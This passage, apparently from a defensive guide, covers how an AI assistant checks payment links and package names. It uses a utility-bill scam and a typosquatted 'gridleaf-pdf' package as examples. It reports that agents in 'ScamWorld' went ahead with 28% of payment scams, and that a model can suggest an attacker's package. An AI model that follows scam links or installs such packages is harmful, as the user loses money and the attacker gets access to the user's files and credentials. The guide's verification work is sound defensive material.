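| Compare the destination, payee and amount again | Accepted | Pays $84 |

With only a liveness check, the assistant would have requested the emailed link, received a 200 response and gone on to the payment form. The model might still have detected signs of a scam and stopped. But the agents in *ScamWorld* went ahead in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, compared with 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet.

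If Eastgrid isn't among the saved accounts, the first verdict is unknown. The assistant then asks the user to copy the web address from a paper bill and doesn't offer the emailed link as an alternative.

The procedure can also delay a legitimate payment. Many companies use a separate payment firm, so Eastgrid's page might link to `fastpay.example`, which isn't in the records. The code then stops and prompts the user for approval, with a note that the link came from Eastgrid's site after login. If the user approves, the code can record that firm as approved for Eastgrid's bills only, and next month's payment goes through without another prompt.

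### Example: installing a package that a model suggested

A programmer asks an assistant to extract tables from PDF files with Gridleaf, an imaginary open-source project. The assistant writes `pip install gridleaf-pdf`, but the project's package is called `gridleaf`. Two months ago, an attacker published malware as `gridleaf-pdf`, with a description that links to the real project's code.

| Step | Verdict | What the assistant does |
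|---|---|---|
| Look up Gridleaf in the employer's package list | Found, with its package name and source repository | Uses the listed name |
| Compare the model's suggestion with it | Rejected | Drops `gridleaf-pdf` |
| Look up `gridleaf` on PyPI | It exists, and version 4.2 is two days old | Continues, but gives no credit for this |
| Compare the provenance of 4.2 with the listed repository | Accepted | Continues |
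| Look for a reviewed hash of 4.2 | Unknown, because nobody has reviewed it | Turns to version 4.1 |
| Compare the hash of 4.1 with the one a colleague recorded | Accepted | Installs 4.1 |

The installer should require a recorded hash for every package that 4.1 brings with it, too, since any of them can run code.

A liveness check alone would have passed `gridleaf-pdf` because PyPI would have returned a 200, and the attacker's code could then have run during installation with the programmer's access to files and passwords.

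Many programmers have no employer's list. For them, the assistant can find the package name in the project's documentation, show the programmer the name and the repository, and save both once the programmer approves. If the programmer asked for PDF tables without naming a project, the model has chosen both the project and the package name, so the assistant should ask the programmer to approve both.

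For a quick experiment, the assistant could install the package in a sandbox that contains no passwords and can't reach the company's network. This protects the programmer's machine. The package still needs the full set of checks before anyone adds it to the company's product, where it would run outside the sandbox.
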